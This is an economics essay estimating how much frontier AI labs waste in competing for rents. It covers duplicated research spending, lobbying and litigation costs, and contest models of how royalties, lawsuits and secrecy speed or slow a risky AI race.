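Business stealing is the part of a firm's gain from innovation that it takes from a rival. It gives firms a reason to do too much research. Knowledge spillovers lead firms to do too little, because a firm earns nothing when others learn from its results.

The two effects are hard to separate, since a firm's competitors are often the ones that learn from it. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) separated them by using American firms' patents to measure how similar their technology was, and their sales to measure how much their markets overlapped. This works because firms can use similar technology but sell to different customers, or the reverse. Research by technologically similar firms raised a firm's value, while research by its competitors lowered it. The gain from spillovers was larger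 than the loss from competitors' research, and the social return to research was at least twice the private return.

*Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2018) updated the estimates with 1,985 firms and data up to 2015, and found a wider gap. It estimated that one more dollar of research raises the economy's output by 57.7 cents and the firm's own by 13.6 cents, about 10 of which come from business stealing. This assumes that half of what a firm loses to rivals' research is lost output and the other half is lower prices. Even so, the result suggests that society can still benefit from a firm doing more research when the firm does it mostly to take its rivals' customers.

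*A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (2022), by the economists Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers, instead nets out business stealing and imitation for the whole economy at once. Their baseline return averages 67 percent, according to *May 2025 Updates* (2025), though this covers government research as well as private.

Research can have a high average return even when too many teams are competing for the same prize. *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) shows that competing researchers put too many resources into the most valuable problems. Suppose there are ten teams, one problem worth 100 and many others worth 20 each, and any one team can solve any problem. Teams join the race for the 100 until each can expect only 20 from it, which happens when five have joined. The other five each solve a smaller problem, so the ten teams produce 200 in total.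 If only one team had worked on the big problem, they would have produced 280. So society may spend too little on research as a whole and still spend too much on building frontier models.

### Is frontier AI an exception?

Frontier labs differ from the average firm in these studies. They build similar products by similar methods, so they duplicate a lot of work. They also publish less about their best models than academic researchers would. This weakens spillovers, although knowledge still leaks through distillation and when staff change jobs.

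Leads are also short. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracks weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch models by changing one line of code. A typical frontier model lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks and 96 percent within a year. Newer models from rival labs took about four fifths of what it lost. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* similarly argues that labs will find it hard to lock in customers.

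This looks like a textbook case of business stealing, but Zhang and colleagues conclude that labs invest too little. In their model, what matters is whether the profit a lab takes from rivals exceeds the benefit that users get without paying for it. The ratio of the two is

(1 − s₀ − s) / (1 − s)

where s is the lab's own market share and s₀ is the share of open models sold at cost. If the lab has 20 percent and open models have 20 percent, the ratio is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. For every dollar of unpaid benefit to users, the lab takes 75 cents from its rivals, so its incentive to improve the model is still too weak. The ratio is below 1 whenever open models have any customers, because winning those customers takes no profit from a rival.

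The result depends on the form of demand the model assumes. It also holds rivals' investment plans fixed, which leaves out much of how labs in a race respond to each other. The result could also fail if labs charge higher margins than the model predicts, and the marketplace's customers switch more easily than most. Even if users would benefit from better models, five labs don't necessarily each need to pay to discover the same training method.

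*The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, reaches the opposite conclusion. It models firms competing for a few dominant positions and fits the model to company accounts and disclosed deals. In the fitted model, investment is about 1.5 times the efficient level, and about three times where demand is less elastic. The excess is about a third of all spending in the first case and two thirds in the second. The bank's annual report raised the same concern, warning that intense competition could leave "all firms vulnerable to disappointments in AI payoffs" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

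But only part of excess investment is waste. If the return to society falls steadily from a dollar on the first excess dollar to 40 cents on the last, the excess returns 70 cents per dollar on average, and 30 percent of it is wasted. If a third of total spending is excess, then a tenth of total spending is waste.

The two papers disagree partly because they model different things. Zhang and colleagues study what a slightly better model is worth to customers who can switch, while the bank's paper is about whether all the capital together will earn its cost. Neither measures duplication inside the labs, which matters most for the broad measure.

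### What the money buys

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, up 84 percent from a year earlier. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026) puts their combined forecast for the year at $720–740 billion. Wachter and Wachter put capital investment by the five largest American technology firms in 2025 at $380 billion.

Commitments for later years are even larger. Google has $924 billion of future purchase commitments and another $152 billion of leases and other obligations. 金融界's *五大科技巨头承诺未来数年数据中心等领域投入超3万亿美元* (2026) reports that five companies, the same four and Oracle, have committed more than $3 trillion. These contracts run for years, and part of the money will appear as capital spending when the companies pay it, so adding commitments to capital spending would count that part twice.

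Most of this investment shouldn't go into the broad measure. Amazon's figure includes both its shops and warehouses and its cloud business, which accounted for $51 billion of its $79 billion in the third quarter. Cloud customers will rent computers whichever lab has the best model. If a losing lab no longer needs its chips for training, another lab can use them to answer customers' questions. About 35 percent of Google's technical investment goes into data-centre buildings, which last 7 to 40 years, while servers and networking equipment last about 6.

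The race can still waste money on useful capacity by making companies build it too early. If a company builds a $10 billion data centre two years before customers need it, the early start costs about $1.7 billion at a discount rate of 10 percent, minus whatever the data centre earns in those two years. Servers would also lose a third of their useful life. In *The AI Investment Cycle*, Goswami (2026) describes the pressure to invest as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm prefers to invest heavily whatever the others do, because overspending costs it only money, while falling behind could ruin it.

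Research and training are the clearest part of the race. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the computing cost of a frontier training run at about $500 million and projects $1–10 billion for the next generation. If five labs each did one $500 million run and a single run would have been enough, the four duplicate runs would cost $2 billion, or $40 billion at $10 billion per run. Labs also pay for many smaller experiments, so counting only the final runs would miss a lot of the duplication.

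No lab publishes what it spends on the race, but company accounts allow a rough estimate. OpenAI and Anthropic had combined costs of about $36 billion in the third quarter, or roughly $145 billion a year, calculated by adding their losses to their revenue and leaving out Anthropic's donation charges. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites research showing that most of an AI company's expenses are for computing. If half of the total pays for research and training rather than for serving customers, the two labs spend about $75 billion a year on the race. Gan made the same assumption about computing power. If Google, Meta and xAI together spend the same amount, the race costs about $150 billion a year.

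Researchers' pay is part of this, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) mentions "ever-growing pay packages". Reliable current figures for researchers are scarce, but the adjustments in Anthropic's accounts imply that it gave its whole staff about $1 billion in stock-based pay in the third quarter.

Most of a very high salary is a transfer, because the researcher would usually do the same work for much less. The waste is the time managers spend on recruiting and the disruption to the team the researcher leaves. If the researcher then repeats work the old team is still doing, society also loses what the researcher could have produced instead.

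### Three labs and a prize of 90

Suppose three labs compete for a prize of 90 and spend 20 each, as the lottery contest predicts at r = 1. Each lab spends 18 on work that the other two also do and 2 on ideas that nobody else tries. Doing the common work once and trying all three sets of original ideas would have cost 18 + 6 = 24. If that would have produced the same technology at the same time, 36 of the 60 spent is waste, a share of 0.6.

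In general, if n equal labs all repeat a fraction m of their work, the wasted share is

m(1 − 1/n)

Here m is 0.9 and n is 3. The dissipation rate is 60/90, or 67 percent, but only 40 percent of the prize is wasted, because 24 of the 60 spent was necessary.

The formula overstates the waste because it treats every repeated attempt as useless. If a training method works 70 percent of the time, two independent attempts raise the chance that at least one succeeds to 91 percent. Belleflamme (2014), in *Patent races*, quotes the economist Suzanne Scotchmer's point that races make innovation more likely when inventors have different ideas for solving the same problem. The waste therefore depends on how much the labs' ideas differ.

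Someone with access to the labs' records could measure the overlap directly. They could take a sample of research projects, ask independent experts which ones another lab had already completed, and weight the projects by their computing costs. They would then have to subtract the value of independent confirmation and of any time saved. Staff who have worked at two labs would know a lot about the overlap, although confidentiality agreements might stop them from sharing it.

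Outsiders could estimate duplication from cases in which rivalry changed. If two labs merged and their combined research budget fell by 30 percent while their models kept improving at the same rate, 30 percent would be a reasonable estimate of the duplication between them. A rise in a lab's spending after a rival's release is weaker evidence, since the lab might be trying to catch up or might have learned from the release that a method works.

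Share prices can show business stealing but not the wasted share. If a new model adds $10 billion to one lab's value and takes $7 billion from its rivals, 70 percent of the gain is business stealing, but users may have gained far more than $7 billion. Theoretical benchmarks can have a similar problem. Gan compares racing labs with labs that follow a common rule, but that rule maximises the labs' own interests and leaves out what users gain. The difference therefore doesn't measure waste to society.

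### The narrow total

The narrow measure adds up the earlier estimates of political spending, lawsuits and licensing disputes. The table also includes AI lobbying in the EU, converted at about $1.15 to the euro.

| $ million, 2026 | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| American lobbying and elections | 160 | 185 | 210 |
| EU lobbying | 40 | 65 | 90 |
| Lawsuits | 300 | 450 | 600 |
| Licensing disputes | 170 | 460 | 750 |
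| Narrow measure | 670 | 1,160 | 1,650 |

The four estimates are unlikely to be all too high or all too low. If their errors are independent, a range of about $830 million to $1,490 million is more realistic. But the gaps in the political figures remain, except for EU lobbying, and the table omits most other countries, so the true figure is more likely above the middle case than below it.

### The broad total

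The middle case for the race uses the $150 billion estimate. The low case counts only OpenAI and Anthropic, at $75 billion. The high case counts all five labs and assumes that two thirds of their costs are for research and training, which gives about $200 billion.

The wasted share is 0.1 in the low case, 0.3 in the middle case and 0.6 in the high case. With five equal labs, this is the waste if all five do the same work for an eighth, three eighths or three quarters of their effort. The middle share is close to the one-third excess in *The AI investment race*, and the low share is close to what remains if most of that excess is useful. The evidence from ordinary research is a reason to doubt the high case, but it doesn't rule it out, because it is weak evidence about duplication among a few very similar labs.

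The totals should be compared with both the current surplus and expected rents. American users' surplus of $183 billion a year plus Nvidia's annual profit of $261 billion, minus OpenAI and Anthropic's losses of about $46 billion, gives a current surplus of roughly $400 billion a year. The two labs are together worth about $3 trillion, which corresponds to $300 billion of annual profit if investors want a 10 percent return. That is an upper limit on the labs' expected rents, because some of the profit would be a quasi-rent that repays earlier investment.

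| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow measure, $ billion a year | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Race spending, $ billion a year | 75 | 150 | 200 |
| Share that only changes who wins | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| **Broad measure, $ billion a year** | **8** | **46** | **122** |
| Narrow measure / current surplus | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Narrow measure / expected rents | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Broad measure / current surplus | 2% | 12% | 30% |
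| Broad measure / expected rents | 3% | 15% | 41% |

The share of the surplus spent competing for rents is well under 1 percent on the narrow measure and between 2 and 30 percent on the broad one. The narrow measure hardly affects the broad one. Doubling the middle-case cost of lobbying, lawsuits and licensing disputes would raise the broad measure by only 2.5 percent. Raising the wasted share of the race by one percentage point would add $1.5 billion to it, more than the entire narrow measure.

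The estimate also depends on how one values chips. Nvidia keeps about 56 percent of its revenue as profit, which is a transfer from its customers. If half of race spending ultimately pays for Nvidia's chips, 28 percent of race spending is Nvidia's profit, and removing it reduces the wasted $45 billion in the middle case to about $32 billion. But if chips are scarce, another customer would have paid full price for each chip that a lab uses for duplicate work, so the full price is the right measure of what society loses. The table uses full prices because memory and other inputs are currently in short supply.

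A more wasteful race raises Nvidia's profit, which makes the current surplus look larger, just as the GDP effect does. Measured against users' surplus alone, the middle case is 25 percent.

### Comparison with the contest models

Spending on the narrow contests is far below what the models predict. Suppose only a tenth of the expected rents, or $30 billion a year, depends on laws, lawsuits and licences. In a lottery contest at r = 1, two equal sides would together spend $15 billion a year competing for it, 13 times the middle estimate of actual spending. The explanations given separately for lobbying and lawsuits also apply here.

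The contest models predict total effort, not just the wasted part, so their predictions should be compared with everything the labs spend on the race. The labs' market value is what investors expect to remain after research costs, so it is smaller than the prize. With five equal labs at r = 1, each would spend 16 percent of the prize and expect to keep 4 percent, so spending would be four times profit. OpenAI and Anthropic spend about $75 billion a year on the race, and investors expect the equivalent of $300 billion a year in profit, so their spending is only a quarter of expected profit.

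The formula would match that ratio if r were 0.25, meaning that doubling its effort would improve a lab's odds against a rival by only 19 percent. That seems too low for a market in which models lose customers so quickly. More likely, investors expect profits to grow a lot, in which case today's research budgets are small compared with future ones. Investors may also be too optimistic. If the labs' true value were a quarter of their market value, r would be about 0.63.

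### Errors to check for

The table shows how common mistakes would change the middle case, or the race figures behind it.

| Mistake | Effect |
|---|---|
| Counting a transfer as waste | Adding Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement more than doubles the narrow measure |
| Counting lawyers' fees twice | Adding the authors' lawyers' award on top of their hours adds $102 million |
| Comparing annual costs with a lifetime prize | The narrow measure looks like 0.04% of the labs' $3 trillion value instead of 0.4% of expected annual rents |
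| Counting all of the technology giants' lobbying | Adds $80–120 million, after allowing for undisclosed spending |
| Adding cloud companies' investment to the labs' computing bills | Race spending rises from $150 billion to about $880 billion |
| Treating multi-year commitments as one year's spending | Capital spending looks four times as high |

The mistake with cloud companies is especially easy to make because, as Goswami points out, the same money moves between a few firms. A chip maker may invest in a lab, which pays a cloud company, which buys chips from the chip maker. Each payment appears in somebody's accounts, but the only resources used up are the work, materials and electricity that went into the chips and the data centre.

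The table assigns all $79 million of election spending by AI super PACs to 2026, although the figure covers a two-year cycle. Spreading it evenly over both years would lower the narrow measure by about $40 million, or 3 percent, which is much less than the uncertainty about licensing disputes.

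## Whether the contests speed up or slow down the race

The amount a dispute wastes is a poor guide to its effect on the speed of AI development. A royalty to publishers is only a transfer, so it wastes nothing, but it can change how fast labs develop AI because it reduces what a lab gains by winning the race. Lawyers' hours are waste, yet a rich lab that pays for them may do as much research as before.

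### The channels from rents to speed

If two labs compete for a prize of 100 in a lottery contest at r = 1, each spends 25 on research. If the winner has to pay 20 in royalties, the net prize is 80 and each lab spends 20. A law that raised the winner's profit to 120, perhaps by giving it exclusive government contracts, would increase each lab's spending to 30.

A fixed legal bill can leave research spending unchanged. If each lab owes 10 whether or not it wins, another dollar of research still brings in as much as before, so both labs keep spending 25 and each one's expected gain falls from 25 to 15. But a lab with only 30 in the bank can now afford just 20 of research. Its rival's best reply is to spend 24.7, and the poorer lab's chance of winning falls from 50 to 45 percent.

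The lawsuit that book authors brought against Anthropic involved both a fixed bill and a possible royalty. The $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books resembles a fixed bill because it doesn't grow with Anthropic's later sales. It equals about 9 percent of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the judge in the case treated training on lawfully acquired books as fair use. If other courts do the same, labs will avoid royalties on many future models, which could affect the pace of research more than the settlement did.

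A bill that a lab can easily pay this year might still slow it later. OpenAI is losing money, so its research depends on investors covering the losses, and a large legal liability could make them less willing to do so.

Courts and local governments can also delay labs directly. An injunction, a court order to stop doing something, can take a product off the market or halt work on it. A fight over a permit can hold up a data centre even if the lab has plenty of money.

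Removing legal friction can therefore both reduce waste and speed up the race. In the royalty example, suppose the labs and publishers also spend 10 on lawyers arguing over the royalty. Abolishing the royalty by law would save that 10, but it would also speed up the race by raising the labs' combined research spending from 40 to 50. If 30 percent of the extra research spending only changes who wins, as in the middle case for the broad measure, waste in the race would rise by 3, and total waste would fall by 7.

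### What a month of delay is worth

Gan models how the prize affects the speed of a dangerous race. The model covers a "takeoff period", from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to put into research on more capable AI. More research ends the period sooner but raises the risk of a catastrophe, such as humans losing control of AI. A catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's future profits.

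The model measures danger as a hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs. Hazards add up over time, so 1 percent a month for a year makes a catastrophe about 11 percent likely. Delay gives safety researchers more time to learn before each new level of capability, but it also adds months of running dangerous models. At the racing pace, if all the labs delay by a month, the cumulative hazard falls by 8.3 percentage points, after subtracting the effect of longer exposure.

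A numerical example shows why the labs don't go any slower. Three labs compete for a prize of 300, and each also has a business worth 100 whether or not it wins. When they are level, each expects 200, a third of the prize plus its own business. Arriving a month earlier raises a lab's chance of winning by 1.67 percentage points, which is worth 5, or 2.5 percent of 200. It also brings the money forward by a month, which is worth another 0.25 percent. A month's delay therefore costs a lab 2.75 percent of the 200 it expects.

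Each lab causes a third of the danger, so when it delays alone, it removes only a third of the hazard that all three could remove together. It will slow down only if a month's delay by all three would cut the hazard by at least 3 × 2.75 = 8.25 percentage points. Gan calls this the racing hurdle. In general it is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of labs and κ is the contest's decisiveness, here 7.5 percent a month. The prize's share of the industry's total value is π, which is 300/600 or 0.5 in the example. Here r is the monthly discount rate rather than the exponent in Tullock's formula.

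Under a common rule, all the labs use the same research share, so none gains or loses a lead. A month's delay costs them only 0.25 percent, from receiving their money later, and it removes the full hazard. They accept the delay if it cuts the hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points a month, compared with 8.3 percentage points when they race.

| Three labs | Computing power used for research | Takeoff period, months | Chance of catastrophe |
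|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Racing for a prize two thirds smaller | 8% | 29 | 49% |
| Common rule that allows at most 12 months' delay | 8% | 30 | 47% |
| Racing, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.3% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

In the second row, the prize falls from 300 to 100, which lowers its share of the industry's value from 0.50 to 0.25. The smaller prize slows the labs almost as much as a common rule with a 12-month limit does, even though nobody regulates their research.

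Realistic royalties would take much less than two thirds of the prize. If they took a tenth, interpolating between Gan's results suggests that research's share of computing power would fall to about 41 percent and the takeoff period would last about 19 months. Even a tenth is far more than labs appear to pay now, since the known annual fees for news and forum posts are 0.2 percent of Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue. But a royalty of just 2 percent of revenue would take 13 percent of the profit of a lab with a 15 percent margin, unless the lab could raise its prices.

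### Who pays matters as much as how much

A royalty slows Gan's labs only if it reduces the prize relative to what they would have anyway. If every lab pays the same percentage of all its profits, the prize and the value of its other businesses shrink in proportion, so π and the pace stay the same. The same royalty does reduce effort in a lottery contest, because labs there spend money on research, and the royalty lowers the prize without lowering that cost. In Gan's model, labs gain speed by risking their future profits, which the royalty also reduces.

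| Change | Lottery contest | Gan's model |
|---|---|---|
| Only the winner pays a royalty | Slower | Slower |
| Every lab pays the same percentage of its profits | Slower | No change |
| Every lab pays a fixed bill now | No change, unless a lab is short of money | No change |
| Every lab will owe a fixed sum after the race | No change | Faster |
| The winner shares its prize with the losers | Slower | Slower |

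In the fourth row, debt surprisingly speeds up the race. If each lab will owe 20 after the race, its other business is worth only 80, and the prize makes up 56 percent of the industry's value instead of half. The labs have less to lose in a catastrophe, so they put more than 75 percent of their computing power into research, and the takeoff period falls to less than 16 months. A large settlement could have this effect if every lab owed one, though a lab that struggled to borrow because of it might slow down instead.

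Laws that favour AI companies can also either speed up or slow down the race. A government contract that only the leading lab can win makes the prize larger. A rule that guarantees every lab a profitable business leaves the losers better off, which in Gan's model would slow the race. Estimators should therefore consider how a law changes the gap between the rewards for first and second place, as well as how much it is worth to the industry.

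Sharing the prize with the losing lab narrows the gap between winning and losing more than paying the same amount to outsiders. If the winner gets 100 and the loser nothing, the gap falls to 80 when the winner pays 20 to publishers, and to 60 when it pays 20 to the loser. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) finds that sharing a large enough part of the prize removes the incentive to deploy dangerous AI before a rival does.

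Tan disagrees with Gan about whether danger slows labs down. In Tan's model, a catastrophe does both competitors the same harm whichever of them deploys first, so the possibility of one, however large, doesn't deter either from deploying. This assumes that holding back makes no one safer, because the rival will deploy anyway. It also assumes that the winner takes nearly everything, which doesn't fit today's market well, since several labs sell models at once. In Gan's model, each lab can reduce the danger by slowing down, which seems more realistic while several labs are still training models.

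### How far to trust the numbers

Gan took two illustrative inputs, the 18 months and the 75 percent chance of catastrophe, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also fitted the contest's decisiveness to an assumed level of research. The model therefore shows how strong the incentive to hurry would have to be if labs facing that much danger still moved that fast. It isn't evidence that a race would last 18 months or that the prize drives it.

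The results are weaker if the danger is lower. With a 25 percent chance of catastrophe in the race, the racing hurdle is 1.7 percentage points a month instead of 8.3. A common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 21 percentage points, to 3.8 percent, compared with 69 points in the main case.

The prize also explains less of the difference between racing and the common rule. Gan considers two reasons why labs race. They want the prize, and each ignores the harm its research could do to the others. In the main case, removing the prize for speed first closes 91 percent of the gap in catastrophe risk, but removing it after labs already take full account of the harm to one another closes only 39 percent. The average is 65 percent, so citing only the 91 percent would overstate the role of rents. In the 25 percent case, the figures are 69 and 20 percent, with an average of 44.

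If the chance of catastrophe is below about 12 percent, labs would put more than half of their computing power into research even without a prize for speed. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10 percent. Those surveys don't assume a takeoff at full speed, so the right figure for the model is probably higher, but it might not be as high as 75 percent.

Delay also helps only if safety research makes progress. If safety researchers learned nothing from an extra month, delay would only prolong the danger, and neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would slow down. The model leaves out customer revenue during the takeoff period. A lab that earns a lot from its current AI models might put less computing power into research, or use the revenue to buy more computers.

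### Delaying one lab or all of them

Most lawsuits hit one lab at a time. Gan's results on voluntary restraint give some idea of what happens when one lab slows and its rivals don't have to. If one of the three labs cuts research to 0.06 percent of its computing power, the other two reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent. By Gan's formula for arrival dates, this delays the rivals by only about two months, from 18 months to 20. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction a common rule would bring.

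When the first lab slows only slightly, its rivals might speed up. With three labs, the rivals slow down if the prize is more than three times the value of a lab's other business, and speed up if it is less. In the main calibration the prize is exactly three times that value, so small changes in the first lab's speed have almost no effect on its rivals. A royalty that reduced the prize would push the industry towards the case where rivals speed up.

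Suppose three labs were tied and a court ordered one of them to destroy a model, as The New York Times has requested in its case against OpenAI. If replacing the model took four months, the lab's chance of winning would fall from 33 to 27 percent in Gan's calibration, so it would pay up to 6 percent of the prize to avoid the order. A settlement would prevent the delay, and its effect on speed would depend on whether the lab could afford the payment.

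Permit fights can slow every lab if they affect enough data centres. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. If local opposition stopped all growth in computing power for the first three months, and the labs kept half their computing power in research, the takeoff period would last about 19.9 months instead of 18. The delay is shorter than three months because research continues on existing computers. In practice it would probably be even shorter, because companies can build elsewhere.

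A delay that affects every lab equally doesn't change anyone's odds of winning, so it leaves the incentive to hurry in place.

Full publication removes that incentive, because no lab could get ahead if every lab published its findings on capabilities immediately. Each lab's research would also move all the others forward and add to a danger they share. Gan proves that the labs would then choose the same total research effort as under the common rule, 0.06 percent of computing power in the main calibration.

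This suggests that trade-secret suits and efforts to stop distillation could speed up the race by helping a lab keep its lead. But real publication would fall well short of the ideal. Labs that delayed publication would keep a lead during the delay, and they could still do some research in private. Foreign rivals would also read the findings, which Gan's model doesn't account for. If the findings helped those rivals catch up, publication could bring more competitors into the race.

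### How far labs go before stopping

In Gan's model, labs choose how fast to race toward a fixed finish. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms develop technology at a fixed speed and choose when to stop. Each firm can stop only once, after which it keeps earning profits from the technology it already has. Developing more advanced technology creates the danger, so the danger ends when both firms have stopped.

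Continuing a little longer raises a firm's future profits but risks losing them all. When the firms are level, each gains at the rate β + γ/2, the growth rate of the prize plus half the contest's decisiveness. The hazard starts at h and grows at the rate g. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where the hazard equals the gain:

stopping ceiling = (1/g) · ln((β + γ/2)/h)

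With β = 0.3, h = 0.2 and g = 0.4, the ceiling is about 1.0 without rivalry. Raising γ from 0 to 1 increases it to about 3.5. The hazard at the ceiling rises from 0.3 to 0.8, and the chance of a disaster before the firms reach it rises from 22 to 78 percent. The units are arbitrary, so 3.5 isn't a number of years.

The firms may stop before the ceiling, but Fudenberg and Koh also prove that the leading firm goes at least as far as it would if its rival had never started. With γ = 1, that lower limit is about 1.9, nearly twice as far as without rivalry.

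The size of the prize doesn't appear in the formula, so a royalty that took the same percentage of profits at every level of technology would leave the ceiling unchanged, as it leaves the pace unchanged in Gan's model. A royalty whose rate rose as a lab's technology improved would lower the ceiling by making further progress less profitable.

Each firm can prefer to stop if the other does too. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who said in January 2026 that they would favour slowing down if their competitors did the same. Amodei added that such an agreement would be hard to enforce.

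Secrecy can make stopping harder. If a firm takes too long to notice that its rival has stopped, the rival loses ground in the meantime. The model then has an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. Labs keep secrets partly to protect their rents, so those rents could prolong the race even if they didn't make it faster. But a lab could keep its training methods secret and still let inspectors confirm that it had stopped training.

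### Evidence from patent suits

Patent law offers a test of whether injunctions discourage research. Until 2006, American courts almost automatically ordered a company that infringed a patent to stop using the technology. Research in Motion, the maker of the BlackBerry, paid the patent owner NTP more than $610 million to settle a dispute over patents that covered only a small part of the BlackBerry system. The payment was more than half of the company's revenue in the previous year, and some of NTP's patent claims later turned out to be invalid.

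In 2006 the Supreme Court ended automatic injunctions for patent infringement in *eBay v. MercExchange*. In *Roadblock to Innovation*, Mezzanotti (2017) compared firms in fields with many patent suits to firms in fields with fewer. After the ruling, firms one standard deviation more exposed to suits increased research spending, relative to their assets, by 8 percent more than less exposed firms. Among almost 20,000 innovative firms, the more exposed also increased patent applications by 3 percent more, and the average quality of their patents did not fall.

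Research increased most at firms that were short of money, which supports the idea that legal costs divert funds from research. The journal version of *Roadblock to Innovation* concludes that patent suits also reduce the returns to research. Even a rich firm can have reason to do less research if an injunction might stop it from selling the result.

The comparison can't show how much total research changed. If the more exposed firms hired researchers away from the others, part of the 8 percent would be a shift between firms.

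Cohen, Gurun and Kominers (2019), in *Patent Trolls*, tracked public companies sued by patent owners that don't make products. Those that lost in court or settled later invested about 20 percent less in research than similar companies. These patent owners mostly sued companies with plenty of cash. A company with one standard deviation more cash was 7.4 percentage points more likely to be sued, roughly double the usual chance.

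This doesn't fit well with the claim that legal bills slow only firms that are short of money. The companies may have expected more suits if they kept working in the same field, which would have made research there less profitable. Or some may have settled because they already planned to do less research there. Cohen and colleagues compare companies that looked alike beforehand, but that can't rule out differences in their plans.

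Weaker patent rights could also reduce research by firms that depend on licence fees. *The Impact of Non-Practising Entities on Investment in R&D* (Bergin, 2016) shows in a theoretical model that a patent owner that doesn't make products can increase total research investment if it invests in good faith. An AI example might be a small company that invents a better training method but can't afford to train a frontier model. If the labs could use the method for free, the company would have less reason to develop it.

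### Evidence from copyright rulings

The closest precedent for AI training may be a dispute over video recorders. In 2006 the cable company Cablevision announced a service that stored customers' recordings on its own computers instead of in their homes. Television and film companies sued for copyright infringement and won at first, but in 2008 an appeals court ruled for Cablevision. Investors saw the decision as good news for cloud computing, because other companies also stored customers' films and music.

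*Lost in the Clouds* (Lerner and Rafert, 2015) estimates that the ruling, together with opposite rulings in France and Germany, led to between $728 million and $1.3 billion in additional venture capital for American cloud companies over two and a half years. Venture investment in French and German cloud companies fell relative to the rest of the European Union after those countries' rulings.

The study supports the claim that a favourable ruling attracts investment, but a trade association for technology companies paid for part of it. The American estimate also depends on a comparison with Europe during and after the financial crisis, when venture investment could have diverged for other reasons. The contrast within Europe makes the ruling a more convincing explanation. Lerner and Rafert say they can't tell whether society benefited, since the rulings may also have affected established companies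 and the creation of new works.

Start-ups are also more vulnerable to lawsuits than frontier labs. Venture investors told Lerner and Rafert that negotiating licences with content owners would have been too expensive for the young cloud companies. Record companies had earlier sued investors in the music-sharing service Napster, who reportedly paid more than $100 million to settle. OpenAI and Anthropic can afford both lawyers and licences, so a favourable copyright ruling would probably increase investment in small AI companies by a larger percentage than in the leading labs.

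For the leading labs, the contests' effect on expected profits probably matters more than the legal bills. The middle estimate of the narrow measure is less than 1 percent of race spending, and the labs pay only part of it. If a ruling changed the annual profits investors expect from the labs by 10 percent, the change would be about $30 billion.

These patent and copyright studies measure research spending, patents and investment rather than delays to AI models. A direct test would compare a lab's planned and actual training dates when a court order or new rule affected it but not its rivals. Release dates alone could mislead, because a lab might keep a finished model out of one country while its research continued. For permit fights, a researcher could compare data centres that faced local opposition with similar ones that didn't, and check whether the labs rented computing power elsewhere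 during any delay.

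## Whether the contests concentrate frontier development

A legal bill that hardly slows a frontier lab can put a small company out of business. The New York Times spends about $15 million a year on its AI lawsuits. Matching that would cost Anthropic about 0.02 percent of its annual revenue, but many start-ups don't have $15 million in the bank.

### Fixed costs and the number of contestants

Suppose three equal firms compete for a prize of 90 in a lottery contest at r = 1. Each spends 20 and expects to gain 10. If each firm must also pay a fixed 12 to take part, for in-house lawyers, data licences and compliance staff, each of the three would expect to lose 2, so one leaves.

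| Contestants | Each spends on the contest | Total | Each expects to gain | After the fixed cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 (22% of the prize) | 60 (67%) | 10 | −2 |
| 2 | 22.5 (25%) | 45 (50%) | 22.5 | 10.5 |

Each survivor spends more on the contest than before, but total contest spending falls from 60 to 45. Waste doesn't fall, because the survivors' fixed costs add 24, bringing the total to 69.

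Each survivor ends up with 10.5, slightly more than the 10 it had before the fixed cost existed. Any fixed cost between 10 and 12.5 has this effect. A firm that is confident of surviving can therefore benefit from a fixed cost that it also has to pay.

Small firms usually leave first. A compliance bill of $20 million a year is 0.03 percent of Anthropic's revenue, but 40 percent of the revenue of a company that takes in $50 million.

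The European Union's privacy law, which took effect in 2018, is an example. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found in *Privacy and Market Concentration* that websites soon cut their use of outside technology suppliers by about 15 percent. Concentration among those suppliers rose by about 17 percent, and Google gained market share. The number of suppliers per website recovered by the end of the year, so at least part of the effect was temporary.

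### Raising rivals' costs

A firm can also gain from a cost that falls more heavily on its competitors. Steven Salop and David Scheffman argued in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that raising competitors' costs can be more attractive than driving them out with low prices, because the firm doesn't have to lose money first and hope to recover it later.

If two equal firms compete for a prize of 100 in a lottery contest at r = 1, each expects to gain 25. If one firm's cost of effort rises by half, its rival's chance of winning rises from 50 to 60 percent and the rival's expected gain rises from 25 to 36. The rival would therefore pay up to 11 to raise the firm's costs this much. If both firms' costs rose by half, neither would gain.

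Exclusive data deals can concentrate frontier development. Suppose a large lab earns 100 from being the only licensee of a publisher's archive, and competition would cut profits to 40 each if a start-up got a licence too. The start-up would pay up to 40 for a licence, but the lab would pay up to 60 to keep it out, so the publisher sells exclusivity. The deal doesn't keep the start-up out if it can use another archive instead. The largest news deals also aren't exclusive, since News Corp has sold licences to both OpenAI and Meta. Exclusivity seems more dangerous for specialised material, such as medical records.

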